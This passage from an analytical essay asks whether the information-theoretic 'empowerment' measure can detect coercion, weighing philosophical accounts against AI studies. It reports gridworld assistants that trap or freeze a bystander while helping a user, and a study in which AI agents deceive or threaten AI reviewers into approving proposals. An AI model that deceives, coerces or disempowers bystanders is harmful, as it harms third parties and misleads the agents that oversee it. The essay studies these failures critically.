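The test has a further gap if it uses the channel capacity. The floor depends on effective empowerment, which can stay at zero while the capacity rises. For example, unlocking ten doors that a person never opens would raise the capacity without changing the floor.

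### Stopping at the right point

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest the next piece of code while a programmer types. These assistants often suggest too much, so the programmer accepts a long block and then spends time fixing the part where the assistant made a wrong assumption.

To train a more restrained assistant, Ellis and colleagues took 4,138 programs that a language model had written for competition problems and cut each one at a random point. They used a language model to estimate the probability of the text after each cut, and picked the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold. The assistant learned to supply that continuation and stop. The reasoning is that predictable code gives little information about where a program is going. If the assistant writes it, the programmer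 sooner reaches a point where their own choice matters.

The unpredictability of a text sets an upper limit on its writer's effective empowerment. Ellis and colleagues estimate that limit from a single sample, which is some way from measuring the empowerment itself. An arbitrary variable name is hard to predict, so the method treats it as a significant choice, even if nothing depends on it.

They first tested the assistants on 554 problems with language models standing in for the programmers. They paired each of two simulated programmers with assistants built on each of three models. In all six pairings, the programmer solved more problems with the empowerment-trained assistant than with any of the alternatives. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a conventionally trained assistant, but only two pairings come close to that, both with assistants built on Llama-3.1-8B. In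 those, the share of problems solved rose from 9.7% to 28.2% with one simulated programmer and from 6.2% to 17.6% with the other. Compared with the best alternative in each pairing, the improvements range from 10% to 151%. The tables have no results for a simulated programmer working alone, so they don't show how much any of the assistants helped.

They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each person worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes without an assistant, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained for empowerment, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

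| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. Sixty-one percent of people also found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, but with 18 people that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

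The threshold was much looser in the study with people than in the simulations, where a continuation had to have a probability of at least 80%. Ellis and colleagues chose a setting that corresponds to about 6%, after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it. This setting allows continuations that are far from certain, though the 6% applies to the whole continuation, so ten tokens with a probability of 76% each would just pass.

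Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more of the problem with either assistant. They mostly measured whether people liked the suggestions and kept them, and neither is quite the same as being helped. In half of the simulated pairings, the programmer accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens but solved fewer problems with it.

Approval can be misleading outside programming too. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude and found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. "Disempower" has a different meaning there, referring to conversations that risk giving people a distorted view of reality, or leading them to judge or act in ways that aren't true to their own values. Still, the finding is a reason to put more weight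 on the deleted characters in Ellis and colleagues' study than on the 78%, because people who delete less of what they accepted have at least wasted less effort.

### A thousand shades of paint

Economists were arguing about whether to count options decades before anyone built these assistants. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to compare two menus by the freedom they offer the person choosing. They started from three axioms:

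1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of those two.
3. If you add the same new option to two menus, the comparison between them stays the same.

Each axiom looks fairly harmless, but together they imply that a menu with more options always offers more freedom, whatever the options are. They also imply that menus of equal size offer equal freedom, such as a menu of tea and juice and a menu of coffee and milk. By the first axiom, tea alone offers as much freedom as coffee alone, so by the third, tea and juice offer as much as coffee and juice. Juice alone also offers as much as milk alone, so adding coffee to both shows that coffee and juice offer as much as coffee and milk. The same steps work for any two menus of equal size. For menus of unequal size, tea and coffee offer more freedom than tea alone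 by the second axiom. Adding juice to both shows that a menu of three offers more than a menu of two, and repeating this step extends the result to larger menus.

Empowerment gives the same ranking as counting options whenever the result of each action is certain, and it also ignores how good the outcomes are. Pattanaik and Xu call counting "naive", so their theorem can be read as a warning about the axioms as much as an argument for counting.

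The economist Amartya Sen replied to them in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), objecting that freedom also depends on the quality of the options. This goes against the first axiom in particular. Someone who can only go home and someone who can only stay in prison have one option each, but it seems odd to call them equally free. It would be odder still to say that moving the second person into the first person's position did nothing to help.

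Suppose a woman can't leave her house because the front door is stuck, and a robot can do only one job for her. It can repair the door, or it can bring more paint for a wall that she can currently paint in one of two colours. If it brings 1,022 more colours, and she can tell them all apart, the number of possible colours goes from 2 to 1,024 and her empowerment rises by 9 bits. If it repairs the door, and we count only whether she is in or out, the number of possible outcomes goes from one to two and her empowerment rises by 1 bit. Judged by the rise in empowerment, the paint would help her much more than the repair. If she is prone to mistakes when choosing, the extra colours might even make her decision worse.

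A longer horizon would increase the empowerment she gets from the door, as a defender of the measure could point out, but it would also increase what she gets from the paint. Given a week, she could go through the door to the shops, her friends and the railway station, each of which leads to more possibilities. Things that people value, such as health, money and being able to get about, do tend to open up other possibilities, and this is probably a large part of why empowerment works as well as it does in the experiments. But she would also have more time to paint. If she can paint four walls in different colours, the extra paint adds 36 bits, and the door would have to multiply her possible outcomes by about 69 billion to match that.

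We could instead decide that shades of paint are too alike to count as separate outcomes. That gives a sensible answer, and someone has to decide which differences the measure should count. But she can tell the shades apart, so our reason for leaving them out would have to be that they matter less to her than going out. The empowerment test was appealing because it was supposed to work without knowledge of what matters to her.

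## Does coercion always reduce the victim's empowerment?

The empowerment test will miss some coercion if one agent can coerce another without lowering its empowerment. Whether this can happen depends partly on what coercion is, which philosophers have argued about since Robert Nozick published his essay *Coercion* in 1969.

### What makes a proposal a threat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified form of Nozick's conditions for one person to coerce another, which are roughly as follows. The coercer wants to keep someone from doing something, and tells them that if they do it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. They believe him and don't do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

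On this account, a man who orders you out of a room at gunpoint coerces you, but one who pushes you out does not, because you never chose to leave. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls the push physical coercion and notes that many writers on law and medicine think it should count as coercion. The empowerment test can handle the push fairly easily, because the push removes your option of staying. Threats are harder for the test, because none of Nozick's conditions concerns how many options the victim has left.

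The conditions also need a way to separate threats from offers. A robber says he will hurt you unless you hand over your wallet. A travel agent says she will give you a holiday only if you pay. Both attach consequences to your choices to get you to part with money. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare the alternative you like less with a baseline, the situation you would otherwise be in. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, whereas the travel agent is making an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday don't normally get one.

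But "normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick described a case where the two differ. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he won't beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave now does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because without it the slave would be beaten whatever he did, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all.

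The change in the slave's empowerment depends on the baseline in the same way. Suppose he can reach two outcomes on a day that starts with a beating and six on a day that doesn't, and the task is to dig a ditch, which leaves a visible result. With the proposal, he can dig and have six outcomes or refuse and have two, for a total of eight, or 3 bits. Without it, he would be beaten whether or not he dug, so he would have two outcomes either way, for a total of four, or 2 bits. If the owner never beat him, he would have six either way, for a total of 12, or 3.58 bits. So the proposal raises his empowerment by 1 bit compared with being beaten regardless, and lowers it by 0.58 bits compared with never being beaten. Compared with a life in which nobody owned him, the loss would presumably be much larger.

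When the two baselines disagree, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat. Michael Gorr later argued that if preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people can prefer almost anything. Most customers would prefer free electricity, so by this standard a company that cuts off people who don't pay their bills would be coercing them.

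Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline instead. It argues that a proposal coerces someone if it meets two conditions. First, if the person refuses, the proposer will make them worse off than they ought to be, typically by violating their rights. Second, the person has no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat of a beating might meet the second condition if the demand is to sign a contract, but not if the demand is to commit murder.

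The empowerment test has no equivalent of Wertheimer's second condition. If a stranger credibly threatens to trample your flowers unless you say hello, you can no longer both stay silent and keep your flowers. Your empowerment, measured over a suitable horizon, falls slightly, and the test counts any fall as coercion. One could add a threshold, but the number of bits lost would be a poor guide to what someone can reasonably refuse.

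We could build in the first condition by choosing a reference policy under which the influencer treats the other person as he ought to. The test would then get the slave right. But it would need a theory of what people owe one another, and much of its appeal was that it didn't need one. It might also get other cases wrong. An account of coercion that requires a wrongful threat implies that a police officer isn't coercing anyone when he says "drop the gun or I'll shoot" and is entitled to say it. Kiener reports that critics of such accounts find this implausible, since a threat can be both coercive and justified. I think the critics are right about the officer, and a test that compares the suspect's options with and without the threat also classifies it as coercive.

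A moral baseline would also change what the test counts. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, model what people are owed as a minimum level of each of several basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. Their first condition for permissible treatment is that a person who has at least one way of living above all the minimums must still have one afterwards. The empowerment formula would let a thousand new ways of living below a minimum make up for the loss of the last one above all the minimums, which this condition does not allow.

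### Your money or your life

A gunman stops a woman in the street and says "your money or your life". Before he arrived, she had two possible outcomes one step ahead. She could keep her money or give it to someone, and she would live either way. After the threat she still has two, because she can hand over the money and live or keep it and die. Her empowerment is 1 bit both before and after the threat, so the test fails to detect a clear case of coercion.

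A defender of the test might refuse to count death as an outcome, perhaps because the victim would not be alive to perceive it. A gunman's threat would then reduce the victim's empowerment to zero. But this reply fails if a robber threatens to break the victim's arm, because she would perceive the injury.

Looking further ahead is more promising. Suppose that over the next few weeks a life with the money leads to eight possible outcomes, a life without it leads to four others, and death leads to one. Before the threat she could reach 8 + 4 = 12 outcomes, so her empowerment was log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. Now she can reach only the four that follow from handing over the money and the one that follows from refusing, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It has fallen by 1.26 bits, and the test correctly identifies the threat as coercion.

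It may not give the right answer at a longer horizon. If she would earn the money back within a year, then a year from now she can reach the same eight outcomes, say, whether or not she hands it over. The threat takes none of them away and adds one, which is being dead. The change in her empowerment is log₂ 9 − log₂ 8, or +0.17 bits. (If she could have brought about her own death anyway, the change is zero.)

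With the horizon still at a few weeks, which suits the test best, suppose first that the gun is unloaded and the gunman has no other way to hurt his victim. She could keep her money and walk away, so all 12 outcomes remain and her empowerment doesn't change. But she doesn't know this, and she hands over the money because she is afraid of being shot. The gunman has coerced her just as much as if the gun had been loaded. Nozick accepted this sort of case too. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his essay, includes his observation that a successful bluff coerces people into not doing something they were in fact free to do.

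Between the bluff and the certain threat there are gunmen who might or might not shoot. If she refuses and he shoots with probability *s*, her empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E} = \log_2\left(4 + 8^{\,1-s}\right)$$

The 4 stands for the outcomes she can reach by handing over the money. If she keeps it, her choice among the eight other outcomes gives her 3 bits when he doesn't shoot and none when he does, so it gives her 3(1 − *s*) bits on average. That is as much as a choice among 2^(3(1−*s*)) = 8^(1−*s*) certain outcomes. The two sets of outcomes don't overlap, so we can add 4 and 8^(1−*s*). The base-2 logarithm of the sum is log₂ 12 at *s* = 0 and log₂ 5 at *s* = 1, as before. If he shoots half the time, she has 2.77 bits. In that case 13 outcomes are possible, one more than before she met him, but she has less control over which one happens.

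So the calculated loss of empowerment depends on how likely the gunman is to carry out the threat, but whether he coerces her depends on how likely she thinks he is to do it and how much she would mind.

Next, suppose the gun is loaded, he will certainly use it if she refuses, and he will give her a plane ticket and a passport if she hands over the money, perhaps because he wants her to leave the country. If the ticket and passport open up 16 new outcomes, she can reach 4 + 16 + 1 = 21 outcomes, and her empowerment is 4.39 bits. This is 0.81 bits more than she had before the threat, so the test classes him as a helper.

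Philosophers call a proposal like this a "throffer" because it combines a threat with an offer: the victim gets a reward if she complies and dies if she refuses. It counts as a threat under the Stanford Encyclopedia's method for telling threats from offers. That method is based only on the alternative she likes less, which is refusing, and refusing would leave her dead when she would normally be alive. The empowerment formula adds up the outcomes of complying and refusing, so a large enough reward for complying can outweigh any punishment for refusing.

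We could try to repair the test by looking only at what happens if she refuses. If she keeps her money, she normally has eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits, but under the threat she has only one, or 0 bits. The reward then makes no difference. But we would have to specify which of her actions the gunman is trying to prevent, and the repair doesn't solve the problem of the unloaded gun.

It doesn't help with threats to other people either. Suppose the gunman says he will shoot her brother, who lives abroad and whom she never sees, unless she pays. If she keeps the money, she still has eight possible outcomes, although her brother is dead in all of them. If she pays, she has four, which makes 12 again, so the change is zero. Yet the threat has replaced every outcome in which she has both the money and a living brother with a worse one. Krakovna and colleagues' objection to empowerment applies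 here too.

| What the gunman does | Her empowerment | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will shoot her if she refuses | 2.32 bits | −1.26 | coercion |
| Will shoot her half the time if she refuses | 2.77 bits | −0.81 | coercion |
| Bluffs with an unloaded gun | 3.58 bits | 0 | neither |
| Will shoot her if she refuses, and rewards her if she complies | 4.39 bits | +0.81 | help |
| Will shoot her brother if she refuses | 3.58 bits | 0 | neither |

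### Keeping the money and walking away

Philosophers who define freedom as the absence of physical obstacles have faced much the same problem. They hold that you are free to do something as long as nobody makes it impossible. The gunman's victim can still keep the money or hand it over, so he seems to leave her as free as she was before.

One of them, Hillel Steiner, accepts this conclusion and denies that threats reduce liberty at all. He argues that threats and offers work in the same way, by changing which action a person prefers. Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, illustrates this with parking. An offer of $10,000 not to park in a space will normally have more effect than a threatened fine of $10. If the fine takes away some of your freedom to park there, the offer should take away even more, and few people who think of freedom in this way want to say that offers reduce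 it.

Carter agrees that a threat doesn't remove any single action, but argues that it removes combinations of actions. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, attributes this argument to J. P. Day, Carter and Matthew Kramer. In Garnett's example, you may be free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both if they are too far apart. Similarly, the gunman's victim can keep her money or walk away, but she can't do both.

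The victim's options are combinations of three actions: keeping the money, handing it over and walking away. Before the threat, she could do any one of these alone, keep the money and walk away, or hand it over and walk away, which makes five possibilities. The threat removes one, keeping the money and walking away, and leaves four. If the gunman had grabbed the money before she could do anything, he would have removed every combination that includes keeping it. Carter concludes more generally that carrying out an act of violence restricts freedom more than threatening the same act.

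This explains why the empowerment test worked at a horizon of a few weeks but failed at a single step. Eight of the woman's 12 outcomes depended on her keeping both the money and her life. The gunman removed all eight and added one, which left five. At a single step there was only one such outcome, and her death replaced it, so the total stayed the same. Carter's argument is therefore a good answer to the one-step problem, provided that the horizon is long enough for the lost outcomes to matter and short enough that she can't make up the loss.

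The argument also covers many threats that involve no violence. If an employer threatens to fire an employee, she may lose the option of both refusing the employer's demand and, say, flying to New York. Carter traces the loss through a chain of conditional statements. If she refused, the employer would fire her. If she were fired, she couldn't buy a ticket, and if she had no ticket, the airline wouldn't let her board. These statements only have to be true for her to lose that option, and if she gives in to the threat, none of the events they describe will happen.

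This also means the loss comes from the threatener's readiness to act, not from the threat itself. A gunman who isn't ready to shoot, or can't, takes away none of the victim's freedom. Carter accepts this and calls the link between threats and lost freedom a generalisation with exceptions. He lists bluffs, threats the threatener can't carry out, threats to harm someone else, and a priest's threat of eternal damnation, which would not stop a believer from doing anything in this world.

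A threat can even be to *increase* someone's options, and Carter describes the general form. For example, a gambler has asked the local casino to refuse him entry, and a blackmailer threatens to have the ban lifted unless he pays. Carrying out the threat would give the gambler more options, which is what he fears.

Carter argues that the exceptions matter little in politics. A government that wants lasting obedience from many people can't rely on bluffs, because sooner or later someone will call them. Punishing people's relatives would cause resentment, and different people would react to it in different ways, so legal systems rarely do it. This seems reasonable as a claim about governments. It doesn't do much for the empowerment test, which has to judge particular acts. A robber needs his bluff to work only once, and he has no reason to care whether it would work as a system of law. (Kramer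 thinks that threats against other people do remove options from the person who receives them. If the woman often visited her brother, this would be easy to see, but empowerment would fall only if no equally varied set of outcomes took the place of the visits.)

Garnett doesn't think exceptions like these can be dismissed. In one of his cases, *A* implants a chip in *B*'s heart that can kill *B* at the press of a button, and uses it to make *B* obey every order. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and *B* goes on obeying for another five. If freedom is only the absence of obstacles, *B* has been free since the chip broke, because *B* could disobey without consequence. *B*'s empowerment, calculated from *B*'s actual options, would also jump on that day and stay high, even though *A*'s control over *B* hasn't changed.

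One could reply that *A* stops coercing *B* when the chip breaks, since coercion requires a real loss of options. Garnett answers that this would only change how we use the word. *B* is still living under someone else's will, and we would need another name for what is wrong with that. The same applies to the empowerment test. If "coercion" just means a fall in empowerment, the test is correct by definition, but we learn nothing from it about threats beyond what we built into the definition.

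Garnett concludes that having many options and not being forced to do what someone else wants matter separately. Carter makes a related distinction between being free to act and acting freely. A person who gives her money to a gunman is free to refuse, but she doesn't hand it over freely, because she does it out of fear. Empowerment, as a channel capacity, measures only what someone is free to do, while coercion also concerns why they act.

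Effective empowerment depends on how people actually behave, so it does fall after the bluff. Suppose that the woman would otherwise have kept her money and gone on to one of the eight outcomes, each equally likely, which gives 3 bits. After the bluff, she hands the money over and goes on to one of the other four, also equally likely, which gives 2 bits. Her effective empowerment falls by 1 bit whether or not the gun is loaded. But it would also fall by 1 bit if a charity collector had persuaded her to give the same amount to a good cause, so the drop doesn't distinguish coercion from persuasion.

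Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, define coercion between AI agents as changing another agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs, rather than by taking away its options. They told AI agents to persuade, deceive or coerce AI reviewers into approving proposals that the reviewers had grounds to reject. Deception had the largest effect on approvals across the review tasks, and coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect. Some of the threats were to harm a named human rather than the reviewer, and such threats need not change the reviewer's own options.

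The reviewers never gave the threats as their reason for approving a proposal. On Nozick's account, coercion requires the threat to be part of the victim's reason for acting, so it isn't clear how many of these approvals were coerced. The reasons an agent gives may not be its real ones, and a measure of the reviewers' options wouldn't show why they approved the proposals either.

### Offers that leave no real choice

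If some offers coerce, the test has a further problem, because a genuine offer usually adds options. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a millionaire offers to pay for treatment that will save a poor woman's child, but only if she has sex with him. Feinberg thinks this coerces her because the only alternative is unacceptable. If we count only whether the child lives, she could reach only one outcome before the offer and can reach two after it, so her empowerment rises by 1 bit and the test classes the millionaire as a helper. Carter thinks such offers generally increase a person's freedom to act, but he allows that she might accept unfreely.

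David Zimmerman's narrower view would be easier to combine with the test. He thinks an offer coerces when the person making it also keeps the other person from something better. Kiener's example is someone who offers a worker a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. Ben did much the same when he locked Ann in and charged her a coin to leave, and the test gives the same result as Zimmerman's view there if the comparison starts before he locked her in. But if Feinberg's millionaire had nothing to do with the child's illness or the woman's poverty, the test won't count him as coercing her from any starting point, because he has only added to her options.

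## Is a loss of options coercion when nobody threatens or intends it?

When someone takes the last seat on a bus, the next passenger can no longer sit down. If we count only whether she sits or stands, her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0. By the empowerment test, the person in the seat has coerced her, though few people would call this coercion. The bluffing gunman is the opposite case, since he coerces his victim without lowering her empowerment. Losses like the passenger's matter for the test because an assistant that is good at helping one person can easily cause them for someone else.

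### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds for studying such losses. In each, an assistant serves one simulated person, the user, while another, the bystander, pursues their own goal. The people can't walk through boxes, walls or each other. But they can both stand on the same goal square, and each gets a separate reward for reaching their goal, so both can succeed. The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go.

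The four conditions differ in what the assistant can do. In the first, it has a body and can push or pull the boxes next to it. In the second, it can only push. In the third, it has no body and can move any box to an adjacent free square. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander in place for four steps.

The two people learned to reach their goals while the assistant acted at random. The researchers then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant to raise the user's empowerment. They tried four ways of estimating empowerment, including the measures from Du and colleagues and from Franzmeyer and colleagues. In one hand-designed grid for each condition, the assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment with all four estimates.

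Those grids made a loss likely, because each had a bottleneck and the user started trapped in a corner. To check that the result didn't depend on where the goals were, Yang and colleagues moved the key and the goal in the first grid to make 110 versions, and found disempowerment in 106 of them. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the walls, boxes and starting positions never changed and the assistant couldn't see the goals, so it faced much the same problem in every version.

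Yang and colleagues present disempowerment as a weakness of objectives that ignore people's goals. Assistants that try to work out what the user wants may also disempower bystanders, though the experiments didn't include one. An assistant that opens up more of the grid for the user can open it up for the bystander too, but one that aims to get the user to a particular square has no reason to clear a path to any other.

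### How the bystander loses out

The bystander can lose options in four ways. One is that an assistant with a body can stand on the square the bystander wants to reach, much like taking the last seat.

An assistant can also create a bottleneck. In the first hand-designed grid, the assistant frees the user by pushing a box to the right, where it blocks the hallway the bystander needs. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but never did. Yang and colleagues say that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside and leaving the box alone. When they let the assistant push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. Limiting what an assistant can do therefore doesn't reliably protect other people from it.

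The third way is omission, when the assistant leaves a bystander trapped. The fourth is freezing, which the assistant used more and more during training, although it was rewarded only for the user's empowerment.

Freezing one person can raise another's empowerment. Suppose the user can stay put or step onto the next square, but a wandering bystander blocks that square half the time. This is the same problem as the lock that sticks, so the user has 0.32 bits of empowerment. If the assistant freezes the bystander somewhere else, the user has 1 bit, but the bystander has none over the four steps that the freeze lasts.

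An assistant trying to get the user to a particular square gains from freezing the bystander only if the bystander would otherwise get in the way. The choice of reference policy also matters, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander if it can. Compared with that random assistant, one with little use for freezing may leave the bystander better off, while one that freezes at every opportunity will leave the bystander worse off. Adding the power to freeze could therefore raise or lower the measured disempowerment, depending on the assistant's objective.

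Yang and colleagues leave it to future research to set out exactly when disempowerment happens, but a small example shows how lopsided the trade-off between two people can be. Suppose one move leaves the user with eight reachable squares and the bystander with four, and another leaves the user with nine and the bystander with one. An assistant that looks only at the user's empowerment makes the second move. The user gains 0.17 bits from this and the bystander loses 2. An assistant that picked between the moves at random would cost the bystander 1 bit on average, so the trained assistant disempowers the bystander by 1 bit in comparison. The two people's goals don't have to conflict for this to happen. (If the bystander's loss is brief, later gains can still make up for it in the running total.)

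### Counting the bystander as well

An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. In the example, the first move gives a total of 3 + 2 = 5 bits and the second gives 3.17 + 0 = 3.17 bits, so the assistant would now make the first move.

Yang and colleagues tried this remedy in the 106 layouts of their first grid where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. They report that the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in 48%. Their appendix seems to reverse these figures, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55. Either way, the remedy largely worked for the bystander, since even in the group without a rise, its empowerment ended up only 0.59% below its level with a random assistant, a difference that could be due to chance.

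Across the 106 layouts, the user collected significantly less reward with the new assistant than with one that served only the user, while the bystander collected more. In the original layout, though, both people still had more empowerment and more reward with the new assistant than with a random one.

Adding up the user's and the bystander's empowerment doesn't guarantee that the bystander is safe, either. A move that gives the user 4 bits and takes 2 from the bystander still raises the total. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues think would be difficult with many people around.

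Splitting the benefits between two people makes sense as a remedy if the original problem was that one of them got too little. It would be an odd response to coercion, since we don't usually deal with a robber by asking him to give equal weight to his victim's options. Yang and colleagues also call the bystander's loss a harm, not coercion.

### Checkmate, and a rope

A chess player can deliberately leave an opponent with no legal move without coercing them, because both players agreed to a game that allows checkmate. The same is true of a check earlier in the game that leaves only one legal reply, and so gets the opponent to make a particular move. Someone could say that the bus passenger's loss is too small to count, or that the person who took the seat didn't mean to deprive her of it, but neither reply works for chess.

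The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Craig Carr about a coach who threatens to take a player off the field for ignoring the game plan. Carr thinks the threat doesn't reduce the player's freedom in any interesting sense, because the conventions of the sport give coaches that role.

Suppose a person is stuck in a pit, and a passer-by with a rope walks on. As with the trapped bystander, the trapped person loses no empowerment compared with the passer-by doing nothing. But they lose 0.32 bits compared with a passer-by who throws the rope at random half the time, so the test classes walking on as coercion. Walking on may be terrible, but the passer-by isn't making the trapped person do anything.

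### What a demand adds

In research with human subjects, coercion has a fairly narrow meaning. The University of Washington defines it as a threat of harm that one person intentionally presents to another to get them to comply or take part. One of its examples is the loss of services the person is otherwise entitled to. This suggests that a test for coercion could look for a demand, an intention and a violated entitlement as well as a fall in empowerment.

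Suppose the bus passenger had reserved the seat. A man who sits in it and refuses to move has wronged her, but he isn't trying to get her to do anything. If he then demands her newspaper in exchange for moving, and she hands it over, he has coerced her. Yet the demand itself *raises* her empowerment, just as Ben's offer to unlock the door for a coin raised Ann's.

If force counts as coercion, though, not every kind of coercion requires a demand. A jailer doesn't need prisoners to agree to anything. J. R. Lucas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, called imprisonment the paradigm of coercion. By his definition, force is being used against a man if, whatever he tries, he can't do something he wants to do and could otherwise have done by himself.

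That describes the frozen bystander very well. Read literally, it also describes the bystander behind the box, and perhaps even someone whose road home is blocked by a landslide, though a landslide coerces nobody. Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or a group to do the coercing. According to the encyclopedia, Lucas is mainly concerned with how some people enforce their decisions about what others do. On that reading, the jailer coerces the prisoner by deciding that the prisoner will stay put and enforcing that decision. The assistant in the hallway may have made no such decision about the bystander.

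### Did the assistant mean to do it?

Whether a machine can intend anything is a difficult question, but some definitions of intent try to avoid the hardest parts of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses two. The first comes from Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, who also worked on Disempower-Grid. Roughly, an agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its objective better. By this definition, the assistant may well have intended to push the box, but that doesn't tell us whether it intended to trap the bystander.

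Under the second definition, from Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result when it occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. This definition distinguishes the box case from the freeze case. If Yang and colleagues are right that stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, then the assistant gained nothing from trapping the bystander, and the loss was a side effect. When the assistant freezes the bystander, however, it can gain because the bystander stops moving, so the loss is the means by which it helps the user.

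Foresight is harder to establish. The assistants learned by trial and error, and Carroll and colleagues point out that such systems often have no explicit model of the world that we could inspect. Trapping the bystander may also have benefited the user slightly by keeping the bystander out of the way, which would help explain why the assistant did it so consistently.

An experiment could help to show whether the assistant trapped the bystander on purpose. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system changes its behaviour in ways that preserve its influence over someone, the influence looks like the result of planning. We could add a second exit to the hallway, retrain the assistant and see whether it blocks that exit too. If it had trapped the bystander by accident, we would not expect it to block the second exit.

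Anderson (2008) draws a similar distinction in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. Anderson objects that theories which focus on the victim's situation treat the coercer like an accident or a natural disaster, because they consider only how the coercer affects the victim's options. But coercers choose their targets, look for weaknesses and can make the threat worse if it doesn't work. Giving in to them may also strengthen their position next time, whereas getting out of the way of a flood has no such effect on later floods.

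The empowerment test is an especially pure example of what Anderson criticises. The influencer appears in the formula only through the effect of its policy on the influenced agent's options. If an accident and a jailer change those options in the same way, the formula gives the same number for both.

If the test also required intent, it would no longer count the bus seat as coercion, and probably not the box in the hallway either. It would still count checkmate and much ordinary unpleasantness. Grant Lamond argues that the distinctive wrong of a coercive threat is proposing to do something *because* the other person doesn't want it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of someone who arranges for a social rival to sit between two bores at dinner. The rival is worse off, as planned, but this doesn't seem to need any special moral justification.

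### Two pharmacists

Perhaps coercion also requires an entitlement. The chess player and the dinner guest have no right to a better position, while the robber's victim has a right to her wallet. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) illustrates the importance of rights with two pharmacists. In both cases, someone urgently needs medicine and pays $50 for it. The first pharmacist runs a private business, and $50 is a fair price. The second works for a public service that is supposed to provide the medicine free, so the $50 is a bribe.

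Both customers can pay and get the medicine or keep the money and go without, so their empowerment is the same, but only the second pharmacist seems to coerce the customer. The difference is that the second customer already had a right to the medicine. This also shows how an omission can be part of coercion. The corrupt pharmacist threatens only to do nothing, as the passer-by with the rope did, but the pharmacist has a duty to act and uses the threat to get money.

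If coercion requires a violated entitlement, somebody has to decide what the bystander in Disempower-Grid is entitled to. The bystander might have a right to use the hallway, so that blocking it would wrong them, or the user's need to get out of the corner might come first. The grid doesn't specify which. Yang and colleagues suggest that future assistants could combine empowerment with social norms about appropriate behaviour, which would be one way to supply this information.

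But it isn't clear that coercion always involves a violated right. In another of Garnett's cases, *B* is desperately in love with *A*, who tells *B* to cut ties with *B*'s religious community or the relationship is over. *B* has no right to *A*'s continued affection, yet many people think that *A* coerces *B*. Garnett concludes that we use "coercion" for two things. One is a kind of wrong, which depends on people's rights. The other is a way for a life to go badly, which is to be subject to someone else's will. *A* violates no right but makes a demand that *B* gives in to, whereas the bystander in the hallway faces no demand.

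### Down to one acceptable choice

Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which returns the focus to options, looks like the most promising basis for a measure of this kind. Carroll and colleagues summarise it as limiting someone to one acceptable choice. This avoids some of the empowerment test's mistakes. If an assistant blocks one of 16 squares that a bystander would be happy to reach, the bystander loses 0.09 bits of empowerment. The test counts that loss as coercion, but Wood's definition does not, because 15 acceptable choices remain.

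However, if the bus passenger would have been content either to sit or to stand, taking the last seat leaves her with one acceptable choice. So the definition needs to mention purpose, and Carroll and colleagues say that someone who coerces seeks to guide what the other person does. That excludes the person who took the seat, who doesn't care whether the passenger stands or gets off. But a chess player whose check leaves one legal reply would still fit the definition, so it would also have to mention the rules that both players accepted.

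Carroll and colleagues apply the definition to search engines, writing that one could be said to have coercive power if people depend on it for their options and it hides some results to serve its own objectives. As with the blocked hallway, there is no threat or explicit demand, but here the restriction has a purpose. The example fits awkwardly with their claim that coercion involves influence that people are aware of and don't agree to, because people rarely know which results a search engine has left out. A better example would be someone who could see that the search engine was withholding results and had nowhere else to look.

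## Can taking options away be a form of help?

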